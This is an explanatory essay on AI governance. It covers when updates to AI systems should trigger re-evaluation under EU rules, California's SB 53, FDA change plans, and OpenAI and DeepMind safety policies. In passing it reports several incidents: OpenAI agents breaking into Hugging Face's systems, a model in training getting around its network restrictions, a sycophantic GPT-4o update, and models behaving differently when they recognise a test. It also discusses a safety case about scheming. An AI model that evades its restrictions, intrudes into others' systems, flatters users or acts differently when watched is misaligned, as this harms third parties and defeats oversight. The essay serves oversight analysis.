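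A plan also can't cover changes that the provider can't describe. "Install whatever model the supplier releases next" gives a regulator little to examine, because nobody knows yet what the model will be able to do. The plan's acceptance criteria catch only the faults that somebody thought to measure. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o did well on most of its release tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. Providers may be tempted to make their plans very broad. Schnurr notes that they can choose the scope of the first assessment strategically, since a wider one leaves fewer changes to reassess later.

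### Duties for general-purpose models

The language model inside the hiring system may fall under separate rules for *general-purpose* models, which people can use for many different tasks. Schnurr points out that nobody has assessed such a model for one intended purpose, so there is no baseline for judging whether a change is a substantial modification.

Model providers can use the Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025, to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models. Companies that sign it agree to update their risk report when they have reason to believe their justification for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example because further training or new tools have materially changed what the model can do. They also agree to update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

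California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is mainly about disclosure. As enacted in 2025, it requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law sets no threshold for a substantial modification, but large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification qualifies.

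Changing only the safeguards could require re-evaluation under the Code. If a company's justification depends on a classifier that blocks questions about biological weapons, replacing it with a weaker one undermines the justification even though the model's weights are the same. Re-evaluation is harder to argue for under SB 53, because a separate classifier isn't obviously part of the model. A developer could write a definition that includes it, but has little incentive to.

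In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the California law and the EU Code. OpenAI states that the framework relies on legal thresholds for computing power, whereas the company's own safety policy does not, and that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. Computing thresholds are easy to check but don't reflect changes to safeguards, since replacing a filter adds no computing to the model's training.

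### Company triggers and safety margins

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two capability thresholds. A model with *High* capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model with *Critical* capability could create new routes to severe harm and needs safeguards during development too. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI planned automated tests, supplemented by deeper reviews, for frequent updates that don't involve full retraining.

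OpenAI has since added more triggers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Staff evaluate both the model and its safeguards at each stage, and the model needs a safety review before it advances. The safeguards have to change between stages because a model in research has no live internet access, while employees and customers use it with far more freedom, so a result from the research stage can't be assumed to hold in the next.

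Advancing to a new stage is a clear trigger for re-evaluation, but replacing a classifier in a product that customers already use doesn't move the model to a new stage. OpenAI needs a separate rule or its continuous monitoring to catch that change.

Google DeepMind tests at regular intervals and uses an *alert threshold* below the capability level that it considers dangerous. If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that models developed before the next round of testing will not reach the dangerous level. This works only if

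alert threshold + largest possible gain before the next test ≤ dangerous level.

Suppose the dangerous level is a score of 100, the alert threshold is 80, and models gain at most 15 points between tests. If one model scores just under 80, the next could score about 95, which is still below the dangerous level. But if progress doubles in speed or the company waits twice as long between tests, the gain could be 30 points, and the next model could reach about 110 before anyone tests it.

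A new component can also use up the margin without any new training. With the same "high" reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 45 points higher on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness than in another. A margin based only on how fast models improve with training would not allow for that jump.

Anthropic's 2024 policy also required a new comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing (the amount used in training, adjusted for better methods) or after six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar techniques. Replacing a safeguard wouldn't meet either condition. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around published risk reports, so these thresholds are no longer a guide to its practice.

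The laws and the two companies' policies compare as follows.

| Rule | Trigger | What the developer must do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Unplanned change affecting compliance or purpose | New conformity assessment, reusing unaffected tests | Provider first, then authorities |
| FDA change plan | Change described in the plan | Tests in the agreed protocol | FDA approves the plan, manufacturer applies it |
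| EU Code of Practice | Justification for accepting the risk no longer holds, or six months pass | Updated risk assessment and report | Company, which reports to the EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | New or substantially modified frontier model | Public report | Company, using its published criteria |
| OpenAI | Move to the next stage | Evaluation of model and safeguards | Company |
| Google DeepMind | Regular test date | Capability tests against alert thresholds | Company |

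Most of these rules leave companies a lot of discretion, but outsiders are beginning to get more access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire study its internal models and safeguards. The four groups will publish findings, which makes it harder for OpenAI to overlook a problem but doesn't give them the power to stop a release.

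Whoever decides also needs to keep the tests up to date. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, explains that the company reruns fixed tests on successive models to find regressions. But a newer model may easily recognise a test environment as artificial when it seemed realistic to an earlier one, so the same test can create different conditions for each. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the old tests were useful for comparing models, but less useful for predicting how often each would misbehave.

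### How long a safety case stays valid

In April 2026, six outside reviewers published an assessment of DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The safety case argues that the model is unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. It has two steps:

1. To cause such harm, a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and *situational awareness*, which is knowledge of its own circumstances.
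2. Tests show that Gemini lacks at least one of these.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) asks how long the conclusion that a model is unable to scheme remains valid. Situational awareness and some of the abilities needed for stealth also make a model more useful, so DeepMind is trying to develop capabilities that would undermine its argument. The reviewers want the safety case to state what observed behaviour would make it invalid. This seems better than an expiry date alone, since a new tool could give the model a missing ability the day after a test. An expiry date is still useful in case nobody notices the behaviour.

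They also couldn't tell which system the safety case covered, because DeepMind did not specify whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its scaffold, memory, tools and safeguards. The case applied to "internal deployment", which could have meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Without this information, nobody can decide whether a new memory system or a wider group of users invalidates the safety case.

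The reviewers also questioned the first step. They argue that severe harm doesn't require exceptional stealth, and give two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The CrowdStrike case is a strong counterexample, but Knight's loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm, so it supports the general point about weak controls better than the claim about severe harm.

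The review took about four person-months and involved little contact with DeepMind. The reviewers couldn't establish whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. Some of the missing details are easier to excuse in research, but a company that wanted to rely on the case would have to supply them. Outsiders couldn't put four person-months into a review after every update, which is another reason to state in advance which changes matter.

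OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further on timing, proposing that developers have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because new abilities can emerge at each level of capability and make AI harder to analyse than an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

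### The burden of repeated assessment

Re-evaluation can delay training and require more computing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer and assessed each workload before resuming it. A significant number of workloads were still waiting for more secure environments in August. The company's new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing used for the inference it covers. OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got around its network restrictions in September, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from IT之家.

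Delay can also leave people with a worse system. Schnurr warns that a very broad definition of substantial modification would discourage providers from improving their products. Ferrario and Hatherley add that, without updates, a system may gradually become unsuited to the conditions in which people use it.

Suppose the refund agent makes ten unauthorised refunds a day at £60 each, and an update would probably halve that number. If a full reassessment takes 30 days, waiting for it would probably allow 150 extra refunds, costing £9,000. But the update might instead raise the number to 100 a day for the ten days it takes staff to notice, which would cost an extra £54,000. On average losses alone, the shop should install the update immediately if the chance of such an increase is below about 1 in 7.

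The shop can do better than either choice by running a quick test first. At 100 unauthorised refunds a day, the agent fails on 1% of requests, so 300 test requests would have about a 95% chance of revealing at least one failure. That might take an hour instead of a month. A short test won't find rare failures, so it can't replace the full reassessment, but it removes much of the risk of installing the update before the reassessment is finished.

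This calculation works for refunds because the shop can count its losses in pounds and recover from them. A hospital can't weigh a patient's missed deterioration in the same way, and an applicant may never find out that a faulty classifier rejected them. CrowdStrike's update shows how much damage a small change can do when it reaches millions of computers at once. The case for mandatory review is therefore strongest where the harm is irreversible, falls on people who had no say in the change, or spreads faster than anyone can reverse it.

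Some changes don't require a new conformity assessment but still matter to the people who use the system. A doctor may have learned that a risk score of 70 usually means trouble, and a permitted update could make that rule of thumb wrong. Ferrario and Hatherley use the term *update opacity* for cases where users can't tell why the same input now gives a different result. Telling doctors about every update would overwhelm them, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose disclosure thresholds. A hospital might hear only about changes large enough to affect how its staff should rely on the system.
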